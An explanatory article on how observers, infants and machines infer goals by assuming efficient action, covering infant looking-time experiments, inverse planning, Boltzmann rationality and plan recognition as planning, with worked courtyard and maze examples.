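# How machine learning systems infer human goals from observed behaviour by assuming efficient action

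## What does it take to infer a goal from an action?

Goal inference means using what someone does to work out what they are trying to achieve. People do this constantly without noticing, and engineers have tried to build the ability into robots and software. Many of their methods draw on an old idea from psychology and philosophy that people choose efficient ways to reach their goals. If they do, an observer who knows the circumstances can work back from an action to its goal.

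Suppose a woman crossing a courtyard comes to a wall, walks around it, and heads towards a door on the far side. Almost anyone watching would infer that she was going to the door before she got there. Her detour is evidence of that goal only because the wall blocks the direct route. If she made exactly the same movements with no wall there, the door would be a poor explanation for them, because someone who wanted to reach it would have walked straight there. She might instead be avoiding a wet patch, or pacing while on the telephone.

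In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, the psychologist Gergely Csibra (2003) suggests roughly testing whether an action serves an end by asking whether we would still expect to see it where the end did not require it. For example, we would not expect someone who wants wine to uncork an empty bottle. To apply the test, an observer has to relate the action, the goal and the situational constraints, which are the facts that limit what the agent can do, such as a wall, the gaps in it and the agent's walking speed. The observer relates them through the efficiency assumption, which is that an agent takes the available means to its goal that requires the least effort, exactly or approximately. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this the principle of rational action and state it strictly, holding that a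 goal explains an action if and only if the action is the most justifiable one towards that goal that reality allows.

Because a single condition ties the three elements together, an observer who knows any two can infer the third. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, György Gergely describes each combination, and the courtyard illustrates all three. If the observer knows that the walker's goal is the door and that the courtyard is open, he predicts a straight path. If he sees the wall and the first half of the detour, he infers that the door is the goal. If a hedge hides the middle of the courtyard and the walker swings wide on her way to the door, he can infer that something solid stands behind the hedge. Experiments that Gergely reviews suggest that one-year-olds draw all three kinds of inference about animated shapes.

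Gergely argues that an efficient action can minimise effort rather than distance, so a person with a pram may take the long ramp and still count as efficient. The observer therefore has to know how much effort each route takes this particular agent, which a map alone doesn't show.

### Many goals fit one action

Even an observer who can see the wall cannot infer the goal from the walk alone. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. You cannot tell from her hand movements whether she wants to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water, or have a drink, in which case the pouring is only a step towards her goal.

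Inferring a goal from an action is an inverse problem. The observer sees a result and must work out what produced it, but different causes could have produced the same result. Csibra and Gergely compare this with vision, where infinitely many arrangements of objects could cast the same flat image on the retina. People resolve the ambiguity by making assumptions. For example, when a shaded surface could be a bump or a hollow, they see it as if it were lit from above, which is usually right outdoors but can be wrong in a room with a lamp on the floor. The assumption that actions are efficient works the same way. It is a reasonable guess because living things tend to save energy, but an observer who overlooks a constraint on the action will infer the wrong goal even if the reasoning is sound.

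How hard it is to infer a goal from an action depends on how many goals are possible. Csibra and Gergely point out that an animal that cares only about food, shelter and a few other rewards can check an outcome against a short list, whereas for humans almost anything can be a goal. Similarly, a program that picks the best explanation from a list supplied in advance, which researchers call goal recognition, has a much easier task than one that must come up with the candidates itself.

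Assumptions other than efficiency could also narrow down the possible goals. An observer might suppose that an action aims at whatever similar actions have produced before. This works for routines, but it can mistake a side effect for a goal. Running regularly produces sweat, for example, but a man running towards a bus stop is probably not trying to sweat. Observers might also ask what they would want if they were acting that way, which requires the agent to be built and motivated much as they are. Csibra and Gergely think that people use all of these assumptions and that each is useful in some cases. Reasoning from efficiency extends to unfamiliar actions and to agents unlike the observer, which matters for a machine because it has no human body or habits to draw on. However, it is slower and requires knowledge of the constraints.

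Assuming efficiency also isn't always enough to identify a goal, because the same action can be efficient for several goals. A hammer blow is an equally good way to drive in a nail and to make sparks, and the observer can tell which one the carpenter intends only from the half-built house around it. Likewise, the best route to the door is the best route to the doorbell. The observer needs some sense of which goals are likely, which the efficiency assumption doesn't provide.

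### The courtyard as a formal problem

Researchers describe the problem in planning terms so that a computer can work on it. In this example, the courtyard consists of fifteen paving squares. The walker is in one corner, the door is in another, and a bench is an alternative goal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North row | | | | | bench |
| Middle row | | | wall | | |
| South row | walker | | wall | | door |

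A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to work out what can happen next. Here, the walker's square is enough. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping to a neighbouring square or standing still. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Each step takes time or effort, so we can give it a reward of −1, which is the same as a cost of 1. Suppose that reaching the door has a reward of 10 and ends the walk. The goal is then the state with the highest reward.

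Going round the wall takes eight steps (two north, four east, two south), which leaves the walker with 10 − 8 = 2. Standing still would leave her with 0, so the detour is worth making. Without the wall, she could reach the door in four steps and keep 6, so the same eight-step loop would leave her 4 worse off.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. It covers squares the walker never visits, so someone who watches one walk sees only a small sample of her policy. The states, the actions, the reward function and a rule for how actions change the state make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a choice that unfolds over time. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to a in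 s. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if the courtyard had a gate that might be locked, the state would have to include whether it was locked.

Planning means starting from all this and finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The observer has the opposite task. He knows the courtyard and sees the steps, and he has to infer R. To do this he needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how an agent's goals or rewards produce its actions. One can think of it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

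The behaviour model expresses the efficiency assumption mathematically. In the strictest model, the agent always follows a best policy. A looser one, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely but not certain. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe the everyday version of the assumption, long proposed as a principle of intuitive psychology, which is that agents seek to maximise rewards and minimise costs, given what they believe about the world. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, turned this idea into a working method called inverse planning. The method starts with a probabilistic model of agents who tend to act rationally for their goals within the constraints of their environment, then inverts it to infer goals from observed behaviour. When the unknown is a whole reward function, researchers usually use the term inverse reinforcement learning.

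The strict model is enough to show how the wall affects what the observer can infer. If the walker takes two steps north with the wall in place, those steps lie on shortest routes to both the door and the bench, so either could be her goal. Without the wall, no shortest route to the door begins with a step north, so the observer can rule out the door. If, with the wall there, she walks all the way round it and stops at the door, he can rule out the bench. He still cannot tell whether the door is worth 10 to her or 1,000, because she would have taken the same route for any value above 8. He has learned that the door is worth at least the eight steps she took to reach it.

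### The gate that the walker thinks is locked

The discussion so far has assumed that the walker's beliefs about the courtyard are correct. Now the wall has an unlocked gate in its southern square, but the walker believes it is locked, perhaps because it was locked yesterday. She goes around the wall in eight steps, although going through the gate would take only four.

An observer who takes the teleological stance explains an action by its goal and the real constraints of the situation, without attributing beliefs or desires to the agent. If he knows that the gate is open, the agent's detour is inefficient for someone who wants the door, so he must look for another goal, and the bench will seem a good candidate while she is walking along the north row. If he doesn't know whether the gate is locked, he wrongly concludes that it must be, which lets him explain the detour and correctly infer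 that she wants the door.

Mentalistic attribution explains an action by what the agent believes and wants, and the beliefs may be false. If the walker believes that an open gate is locked, her detour is efficient in the courtyard she thinks she is in. Csibra and Gergely (1998) argued that this is the purpose of belief attribution: when someone acts on a false belief, the observer can keep the assumption of rationality by judging the action against a fictional world instead of the real one. In Csibra's scheme, the constraints become beliefs and the goals become desires. The inference is otherwise the same, and Gergely and Csibra hold in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) that the same rationality principle governs both kinds of explanation. Modellers can also include beliefs. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), the agent plans approximately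 rationally for its goals given its beliefs about the world. The observer therefore has to keep track of both the locked gate in the walker's plan and the open gate in the real courtyard.

An agent's beliefs usually match the facts, and when they do, teleological and belief-based attribution predict the same walk, but the teleological kind takes less work. An observer, whether infant or machine, can therefore predict ordinary behaviour very well without attributing any beliefs. To show that an observer does attribute beliefs, a test has to include an agent whose beliefs differ from the facts.

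Where the teleological stance and belief attribution differ, attributing beliefs has a practical advantage. Csibra and Gergely note that an observer with only the teleological stance can change what someone does only by changing the world, for instance by blocking her path. An observer who attributes beliefs can also change what she does by telling her something, such as that the gate is open.

But attributing beliefs gives the observer more to adjust in a problem that already had too many solutions. If he may attribute any belief, including belief in walls that are not there, he can make any walk look efficient for nearly any goal. He therefore needs some constraint on which beliefs he can attribute.

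The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting behaviour by attributing mental states. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, the observer credits the agent with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a walker may wrongly believe that a gate won't open because she tried it yesterday, it did not open, and nobody has told her of any change. Without such an explanation, the observer should assume that a person who has had a good look at an open gate knows that it is open.

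Dennett also claims that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and he applies the strategy to chess computers and thermostats. Goal inference does not depend on that claim. An observer can predict what the walker will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her, without taking a position on what those beliefs and desires are inside her head.

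### Why machines have to solve this problem

One reason to infer people's goals is to help them. To open the door for someone with her hands full, a machine has to know where she is going before she arrives. A machine could also help the walker who goes round the unlocked gate by telling her it is unlocked, but it has no reason to do so if it considers only the real layout of the courtyard and not what she believes about it.

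Inferring goals also helps a robot learn from demonstration, which means acquiring a skill by watching a person perform it. Addressing roboticists, Gergely took up a complaint from their own field that the robots of the time responded to visible behaviour without grasping its intent. Suppose a robot watches a woman take eight steps around a wall, and the wall is then removed. A robot that copies her path will still take eight steps, while one that has inferred her goal will take the direct route of four. The learner also has to work out which actions serve the goal. Csibra and Gergely observe that someone making coffee may lean forward, hum and smile at the smell of the beans, none of which helps to make the coffee.

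People also have wants they cannot put into words, or at least not into numbers. The courtyard example used one number for the door and one for a step, but hardly anyone could write out a reward function for driving through a town or tidying a kitchen. Ordinary language often pushes people into naming something more specific than they had in mind. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "How many?" A machine that watches what people choose and what they go to some trouble for can gather evidence about their wants without forcing them to give such answers.

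## How do infants infer goals?

Much of the evidence that people interpret actions by their efficiency comes from babies. If a six-month-old already expects efficient action, that expectation cannot rest on much experience of how people behave. She can't say what she thinks a moving shape is trying to do, so psychologists infer what she expects from how long she looks.

### The looking-time method

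An infant who sees the same short event over and over gradually loses interest in it, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenter then shows her altered versions of the event and times how long she watches each one. Infants tend to look longer at an event that breaks an expectation than at one that fits it. Researchers often call this surprise, although they measure attention rather than a feeling.

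In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) ended each trial when the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for a minute in total. They moved on to the test once the infant's looking time over three trials fell below half its total for the first three. The parent holding the infant kept their eyes closed, and the person timing the infant's looking did not know which event was on the screen. These precautions matter because the differences in looking time are often only a few seconds, averaged over infants who vary a great deal.

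Infants also look longer at things that are new to them, which is the main weakness of the method. A long look at a test event may mean that the action did not fit the goal the infant had inferred, or only that she hadn't seen that movement before. Experimenters can separate these explanations by making the action that fits the goal the less familiar one.

### The circle that jumps over nothing

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animation of two circles with a rectangle between them. The small circle approached the large one, jumped over the rectangle, and stopped beside the large circle. Once the infants had habituated to this, the rectangle disappeared. In one test event the small circle made its usual jump, now over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the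 large circle.

The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, so they were not responding only to novelty. In this study and a 1999 follow-up, nine- and twelve-month-olds showed the effect but six-month-olds did not. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) reports that the new straight path did not revive the older infants' interest at all.

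To test whether infants simply enjoy watching jumps, the experimenters showed a control group the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, followed by the same two test events. These infants looked equally long at both events, according to *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997). Both groups had become equally used to the jump, so neither its familiarity nor its appeal can explain why only the other group looked longer at it.

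The control does not rule out other explanations. As Liu and Spelke point out, infants might know only that things travel in straight lines when nothing is in the way. They might also learn during the session that this particular circle jumps just high enough to clear the rectangle. The control group might have stopped predicting the circle's movements after seeing it jump over nothing.

Another possibility is that infants attribute goals only to things that seem alive, and that the circle seemed alive because it started moving by itself. In the follow-up, *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra, Gergely and three colleagues removed the evidence of how the circle started moving, and infants still treated its action as directed at a goal. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Csibra found that infants attributed goals to boxes, and concluded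 that the most important cue is variability in what the agent does. This may be why six-month-olds did not attribute a goal to the original circle, which made the same jump every time.

### Goals or associations?

A simpler account is that infants learn which actions go with which outcomes. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy. If they had been following the hand's path, they would have looked longer when it took a new path to the same toy.

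Csibra accepts that infants connected the hand with the toy more than with the location, but he doubts that this shows an understanding of goals. An infant could learn to associate the hand with the toy without understanding that the reach was meant to get the toy. To distinguish association from an understanding of goals, an experiment has to keep the action and the outcome the same and vary whether the action helps bring about the outcome.

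Csibra describes an experiment by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. After the toys in the two boxes changed places, the infants looked longer if the hand touched the original box, which now held the other toy. For a control group, the toys stood in front of the boxes, so opening a box did not help the hand reach a toy. These infants formed no particular expectation about which box the hand would touch. They had seen the same movements end in the same grasp, so both groups should have associated the actions with the toy.

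Infants can also infer a goal when they never see the agent reach it, which is hard to explain by a learned link between action and outcome. Csibra and his colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a large ball chased a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball went around them, and both left the screen before the large ball caught up. The experimenters then widened the gap. The infants looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it followed the small one through the gap. A separate group saw the small ball stop, and looked longer when the large ball went past than when it stopped beside the small one.

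Csibra reports that Laura Wagner and Susan Carey replicated this finding. In their published study, *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (2005), 20 infants saw a chase and 23 saw a control without one. The researchers discarded data from another 19, mostly because the infants were fussy. Such losses are common with infants, but with groups this small, the choice of whom to exclude could affect the result.

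Infants may still use associations. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely propose that infants look for a goal whenever they see an action, and use other evidence, such as which of two objects the agent chose, when they can't infer the goal from efficiency. They cite work by Stephan Verschoor and Szilvia Bíró in which infants tended to rely on efficiency when the two kinds of evidence suggested different goals.

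### From effort to value

To find out whether infants follow a rule about straight lines or compare the efficiency of actions, Liu and Spelke showed them two curved paths. A red ball with a face set off towards a blue cone, a barrier fell, and the ball jumped. In the test, the barrier was much lower than any the infants had seen, and the ball made either a low jump that suited the barrier's height or a needlessly high one. Each experiment had 20 six-month-olds.

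| Before the test | At the test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over tall barriers | A low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| The same jumps, with nothing in the way | Nothing in the way | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| The same jumps, with nothing in the way | A low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

In the first experiment infants looked longer at the high jump, even though they had already seen jumps of that height. A rule about straight lines cannot explain this, because neither jump was straight. The high jump was also faster, which might have attracted infants, but those in the second experiment saw the same movements and showed no preference. But the comparison between the two experiments is rather fragile. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the barrier's position made no difference, was 0.042, and it rose to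 0.081 when the researchers removed one infant who had an unusually large influence on the result.

The third experiment is the most informative because the infants had seen the ball make only pointless jumps, so they had no chance to learn that it acted efficiently or adjusted its jumps to clear obstacles. They still looked longer at the high jump the first time a barrier stood in the ball's way. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants bring to each new situation a general expectation that agents will minimise cost. They acknowledge that for a six-month-old, cost might mean only the length or indirectness of a path.

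If infants do consider how much effort an action takes, they might also use that effort to judge how much an agent wants something. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants a character that jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach a second character, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach a third.

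If getting past the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the less valued character is worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent and the more valued one between 2 and 3. The courtyard walk gave only a lower limit on the door's value, but here the agent's refusals also set an upper limit, so the observer can rank the two goals.

In the test, both characters stood equally close to the agent on level ground. If infants had worked out which character the agent valued more, they should have been surprised when it approached the other one. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it did, compared with 21.8 seconds when it approached the one it valued more.

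The agent had approached both characters equally often and its jumps had all taken the same time, so infants could not have been counting visits or comparing durations. But higher jumps are also faster and cover more distance. To control for speed and distance, Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness. Infants again looked longer at the less valued choice (30.9 against 27.1 seconds). Because both versions involved moving upwards, the third used gaps of different widths, with jumps of equal height and duration. Infants still looked longer at the less valued choice (23.1 against 17.5 seconds).

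The three experiments involved 80 infants, and the researchers registered their prediction and analysis for the gap experiment in advance. Infants could still have relied on a different visible feature in each experiment. But when the researchers compared several computational models, only one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for all three results and those of earlier studies. It is still unclear what infants understand by cost. It might be something like the effort they feel when they lift their own arms, or an idea of physical force.

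### Do infants need to be able to do it themselves?

According to the simulation account, infants understand an action by relating it to the movements they would make themselves. If this were their only method, they should fail to find goals in actions they cannot perform. Yet they find goals in leaps over barriers, which ten-month-olds can't make, and in the movements of a sliding box, which no infant can reproduce. Csibra and Gergely also cite research in which infants expected a person to make an anatomically impossible movement because it looked like the most efficient one, although simulating the movement should have ruled it out.

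A more moderate version holds that young infants attribute goals only to actions they know well, such as grasping. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* argues that infants failed to do so with unfamiliar actions in earlier studies because cues were missing, such as a noticeable effect or different routes to the same end. It supports this with a modified replication of one of Woodward's studies. Csibra and Gergely also cite a 2011 study by Yuyan Luo in which three-month-olds attributed goals to a non-human agent. Infants may still learn something about effort from their own experience, and Liu and colleagues leave open how much of the ability comes from that experience.

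Researchers have also tested these ideas by seeing which actions infants copy. Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds a woman switching on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 75% of the infants did the same a week later. When she was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, only 27% did, and the rest used their hands. If infants copied adults simply because they identified with them, they should have copied her equally in both cases. Gergely and his colleagues argue that infants saw that the woman with busy hands had a good reason to use her head, and that this reason did not apply to them.

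In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) propose instead that something in the scene distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surrounding objects were, they got the opposite pattern. The lamp experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants reason about efficiency, though this doesn't affect the looking-time studies, which used different events and controls.

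### Do infants attribute beliefs?

In 1995 Gergely and his colleagues described the infants watching the circle as taking Dennett's intentional stance, which would mean attributing beliefs and desires to it. Premack and Premack accepted the data but thought they showed only that infants attributed a goal. An infant doesn't have to think an object has beliefs about an obstacle to expect it to change course when the obstacle disappears. Premack and Premack also objected to making rationality a condition for attributing intentions, since that would rule out agents that had intentions but acted irrationally.

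By 2003 Gergely and Csibra were arguing that one-year-olds take only the teleological stance. To predict the small circle's path, an infant needs to represent the two circles and whether a rectangle is between them, but not what the small circle believes about the rectangle. Gergely and Csibra think children later extend this reasoning to beliefs and desires.

The mentalistic reading is that infants already attribute beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely admitted in 1998 that their evidence could not rule this out, because any beliefs the small circle had would have matched the real scene. They also considered a compromise in which infants understand minds but usually skip the extra work of attributing beliefs.

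Csibra and Gergely suggested testing whether the teleological stance depends on an understanding of minds by showing the jumping circle to children with autism, who have specific difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If the stance were only a shortcut within an understanding of minds, these children should also have trouble with the circle. Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would pass, which would suggest that the stance can work independently of that understanding. Nobody had run the test when they proposed it.

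A more direct test would give the agent a false belief, like the walker's about the gate. Suppose an infant sees someone remove a barrier while the agent is away. An infant who considers only the real scene should look longer when the agent returns and takes the old detour than when it goes straight to its goal. An infant who takes the agent's belief into account should look longer when it goes straight to the goal.

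In their later review, Csibra and Gergely accept evidence that infants as young as seven months register what others believe, and that infants in their second year use these beliefs to interpret goal-directed actions. Csibra and Gergely consider it unclear whether infants under one can judge an action's efficiency by what the agent believes.

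## How is efficiency turned into a probability over goals?

An infant who looks longer at a needlessly high jump has noticed that it doesn't fit the goal. A machine that has to act on its guess also needs to know how likely each goal is. A robot deciding whether to open the door for the walker in the courtyard, for example, needs to know whether the door is slightly more likely than the bench or almost certain. The strict efficiency assumption can't provide these probabilities, because it only sorts goals into possible and impossible. It would also rule out the walker's real goal after a single careless step. Modellers therefore treat efficiency as a tendency and use probability theory to infer goals from actions.

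### Bayes' rule

The probability that an agent has a certain goal and also takes certain actions can be written in two ways. It is P(goal) × P(actions | goal), where the bar means "given", and it is also P(actions) × P(goal | actions). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(actions) gives Bayes' rule. Since P(actions) is the same whichever goal we are considering, we can leave it out and write:

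P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For each goal, the observer multiplies the two factors on the right, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing any actions. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The efficiency assumption is used to calculate the likelihood. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that the observer can estimate it by imagining how the agent would plan, and that the closer an action is to the best one for a goal, the more likely it should be. Baker and colleagues make every term depend on the environment as well.

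The best route to the door is also the best route to the doorbell, so the walk is equally likely under either goal. However long the observer watches it, the odds between the two goals remain the prior odds.

### Boltzmann rationality

To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs a behaviour model that allows for imperfect choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

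Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and does as well as possible afterwards. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The odds of the agent choosing one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their Q values), so only differences in Q matter.

In the courtyard without the wall, a first step east leads to a total of 6 and a first step north to a total of 4. The walker is 2.7 times as likely to step east as north when β is 0.5, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 1. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely whatever her goal, so the observer learns nothing from her behaviour and keeps his prior. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of any action that isn't the best falls to zero, which gives the strict model again, with tied best actions equally likely.

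β has no scale of its own. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a β of 2 in one experiment can't be compared directly with a β of 2 in another that measures costs differently. It also has to come from somewhere, and an observer who sets it wrongly will be too sure of the goal or not sure enough.

### Two goals, two steps

Suppose that goals A and B are each six steps from where an agent starts. After the agent takes two steps, A is four steps away and B is eight. How likely is it that the agent is going to A?

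For each goal, the observer calculates the number of extra steps, which is the steps taken plus the steps left, minus the length of the shortest route from the start. This is 2 + 4 − 6 = 0 for A and 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 for B. Each goal gets a weight of exp(−β × extra steps), which is 1 for A and exp(−4β) for B. With equal priors, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)).

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A, equal priors | Probability of A, if B was nine times as likely beforehand |
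|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The same two steps can be very weak or nearly conclusive evidence of the agent's goal, depending on how reliable the observer assumes the agent to be. If the observer starts with a strong prior for B, B is still the more probable goal after the two steps when β is 0.5, but not when β is 1.

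This simplified calculation applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes, whereas a full model would multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. It also counts only one shortest route to each goal. If there were dozens of equally short routes to A and only one to B, an observer who added up all the routes would get different numbers.

The steps already taken add the same amount to every goal's excess cost, so they cancel out when the observer compares goals, and only the agent's present position matters. If the agent walks back to the start, the probabilities of A and B return to 0.50 each, though a person watching would probably think that the agent had changed its mind.

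### Do people judge goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning against human judgements, partly to find out whether observers allow for changes of mind. They showed 16 people animations, 99 in all, of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. They described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall, either solid or with a gap in it, extended up from the bottom edge of the maze. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

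The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the simplest, the agent has a fixed goal and any detour is noise. In the second, the goal has a small probability of changing after each move. The third adds the possibility of a subgoal, such as a shop on the way home. The fourth, which involves hardly any planning, is the rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards.

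In a second experiment, participants saw the longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an agent travel to its goal one or more times and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging the goal during the walk | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
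|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.96 for the rule of thumb is awkward for the theory. On most paths in the first experiment, it gives much the same predictions as planning, because an agent that takes the shortest route to a goal keeps moving towards it. The evidence for inverse planning therefore comes from the paths where the predictions differ. On some of these, the agent went around the wall instead of through the gap, then made moves that suited A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb predicted about equal ratings, since it does not take the earlier choice to bypass the gap into account. When the wall had no gap, the same detour was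 not evidence against B, just as in the courtyard.

The third experiment distinguished the models more clearly. When several paths from different starting points all bent through the same square, participants expected a new path to go through it too. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model attributed the bends to changes of goal and predicted more of them. Only the subgoal model could infer that passing through the square was one of the agent's goals.

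Allowing subgoals is risky, though, because an observer can explain any path perfectly by putting one at every bend. Bayes' rule limits this risk because a goal with a subgoal starts with a lower prior. The observer therefore favours it only if it makes the observed path much more probable than the simple goal does. One small deviation isn't enough, but a large detour is, or the same modest detour repeated several times.

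In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. A model that can't represent a change of goal treats it as noise, so it fits a lower β and the agent seems less rational than it is.

No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments, which could look like choosing the theory after seeing the data. Baker and colleagues answer that an ideal observer would also have switched models, because in each experiment the model that best explained all the agents' paths was also the one that best matched people. That is a fair reply for these mazes, but it applies less well to ordinary life, where possible goals are not labelled and observers are not told that a moving object has one. The samples were also small and came from a single university's pool of volunteers.

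All four models also assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match the facts. They formalise the teleological stance rather than mentalistic attribution. Adding beliefs means planning for an agent that is unsure where things are. Computing the best plan for such an agent is intractable, so modellers have to approximate it.

### When the costs are unknown too

In the mazes, the observer knew how much effort each move took, but observers often don't know this. A child sees a ball on the far side of a fence and leaves it there. She may not want it, or she may find fences hard to climb.

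In 2016 Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people handle such cases with a "naive utility calculus". The observer assumes that people choose what gives them the most utility, meaning reward minus cost, and infers the reward and the cost together. According to Liu and Spelke, children reason in roughly this way by the age of five.

Suppose the ball's reward to the child is either 1 or 3 and the effort of climbing is either 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. With β at 1, the probability that she climbs is 1 / (1 + exp(effort − reward)). If she stays put, the probability that the reward is 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and so does the probability that the effort is 3. Her staying put is therefore equally good evidence that she places little value on the ball and that climbing is hard for her.

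Now she climbs the same fence to fetch a kite, which could also be worth 1 or 3. The probability that climbing is hard for her drops back to 0.50, and the probability that she cares little for the ball rises slightly, to 0.72. The observer learns about the ball from her choice to fetch the kite because both choices depend on the same cost of climbing. An observer who took that cost as given could not have learned this. From the first choice alone, the observer cannot tell whether she cares little for the ball or finds climbing hard. Liu (2021) describes it as an open question whether infants have a single theory that combines what people want, see and can bring about.

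An agent's reward can also depend on another agent's reward. Chandra and colleagues use a model in which a robot shares a kitchen with a living cube of cheese, and each may want to reach a coloured tile. The robot gets a bonus equal to the cheese's reward multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, which is positive if the robot is helpful and negative if it is hostile. The observer infers that number along with the goals. In one animation, a helpful robot acted close to optimally, but the cheese reached its tile without needing help, so the robot went to its own. The observer could not tell whether the robot was helpful or indifferent, because an efficient robot would have acted the same way in either case.

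Chandra and colleagues then chose the characters' moves to make the observer's inference as clear as possible, even when other moves were more efficient. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise how the two characters felt about each other as when the characters planned for their own goals.

### Goal recognition as planning

Inverse planning in this form takes a lot of computation. The observer has to work out how good every action is in every state for every goal, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a warehouse or a computer network. The observer also needs an unbroken record of what the agent did.

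In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) showed how to infer goals with ordinary planning software, which takes a starting situation and a goal and searches for an efficient sequence of actions. Their observer has a list of possible goals and an ordered but possibly incomplete record of the agent's actions. It keeps a goal only if at least one optimal plan for that goal includes the observed actions.

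They illustrate this with a tower of six lettered blocks that someone is rearranging to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees three of the moves: taking T off A, taking R off E, and later picking T up from the table. A plan for "tray" can include all three and still take 14 moves. Plans for the other two words would need more than 14 moves to include all three, so "tray" is the only goal left.

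This is the strict efficiency assumption, and it breaks down as soon as the agent is careless. In one of their later examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals without keeping to a shortest path, and the strict method rejects all six. Their follow-up, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations O and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then:

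P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals. To make a planner account for the observations, Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem that switches on only when the agent has performed all the observed actions in the observed order. The planner needs to run only twice per goal, once with the marker required to be on at the end and once with it required to be off. The planning software needs no changes.

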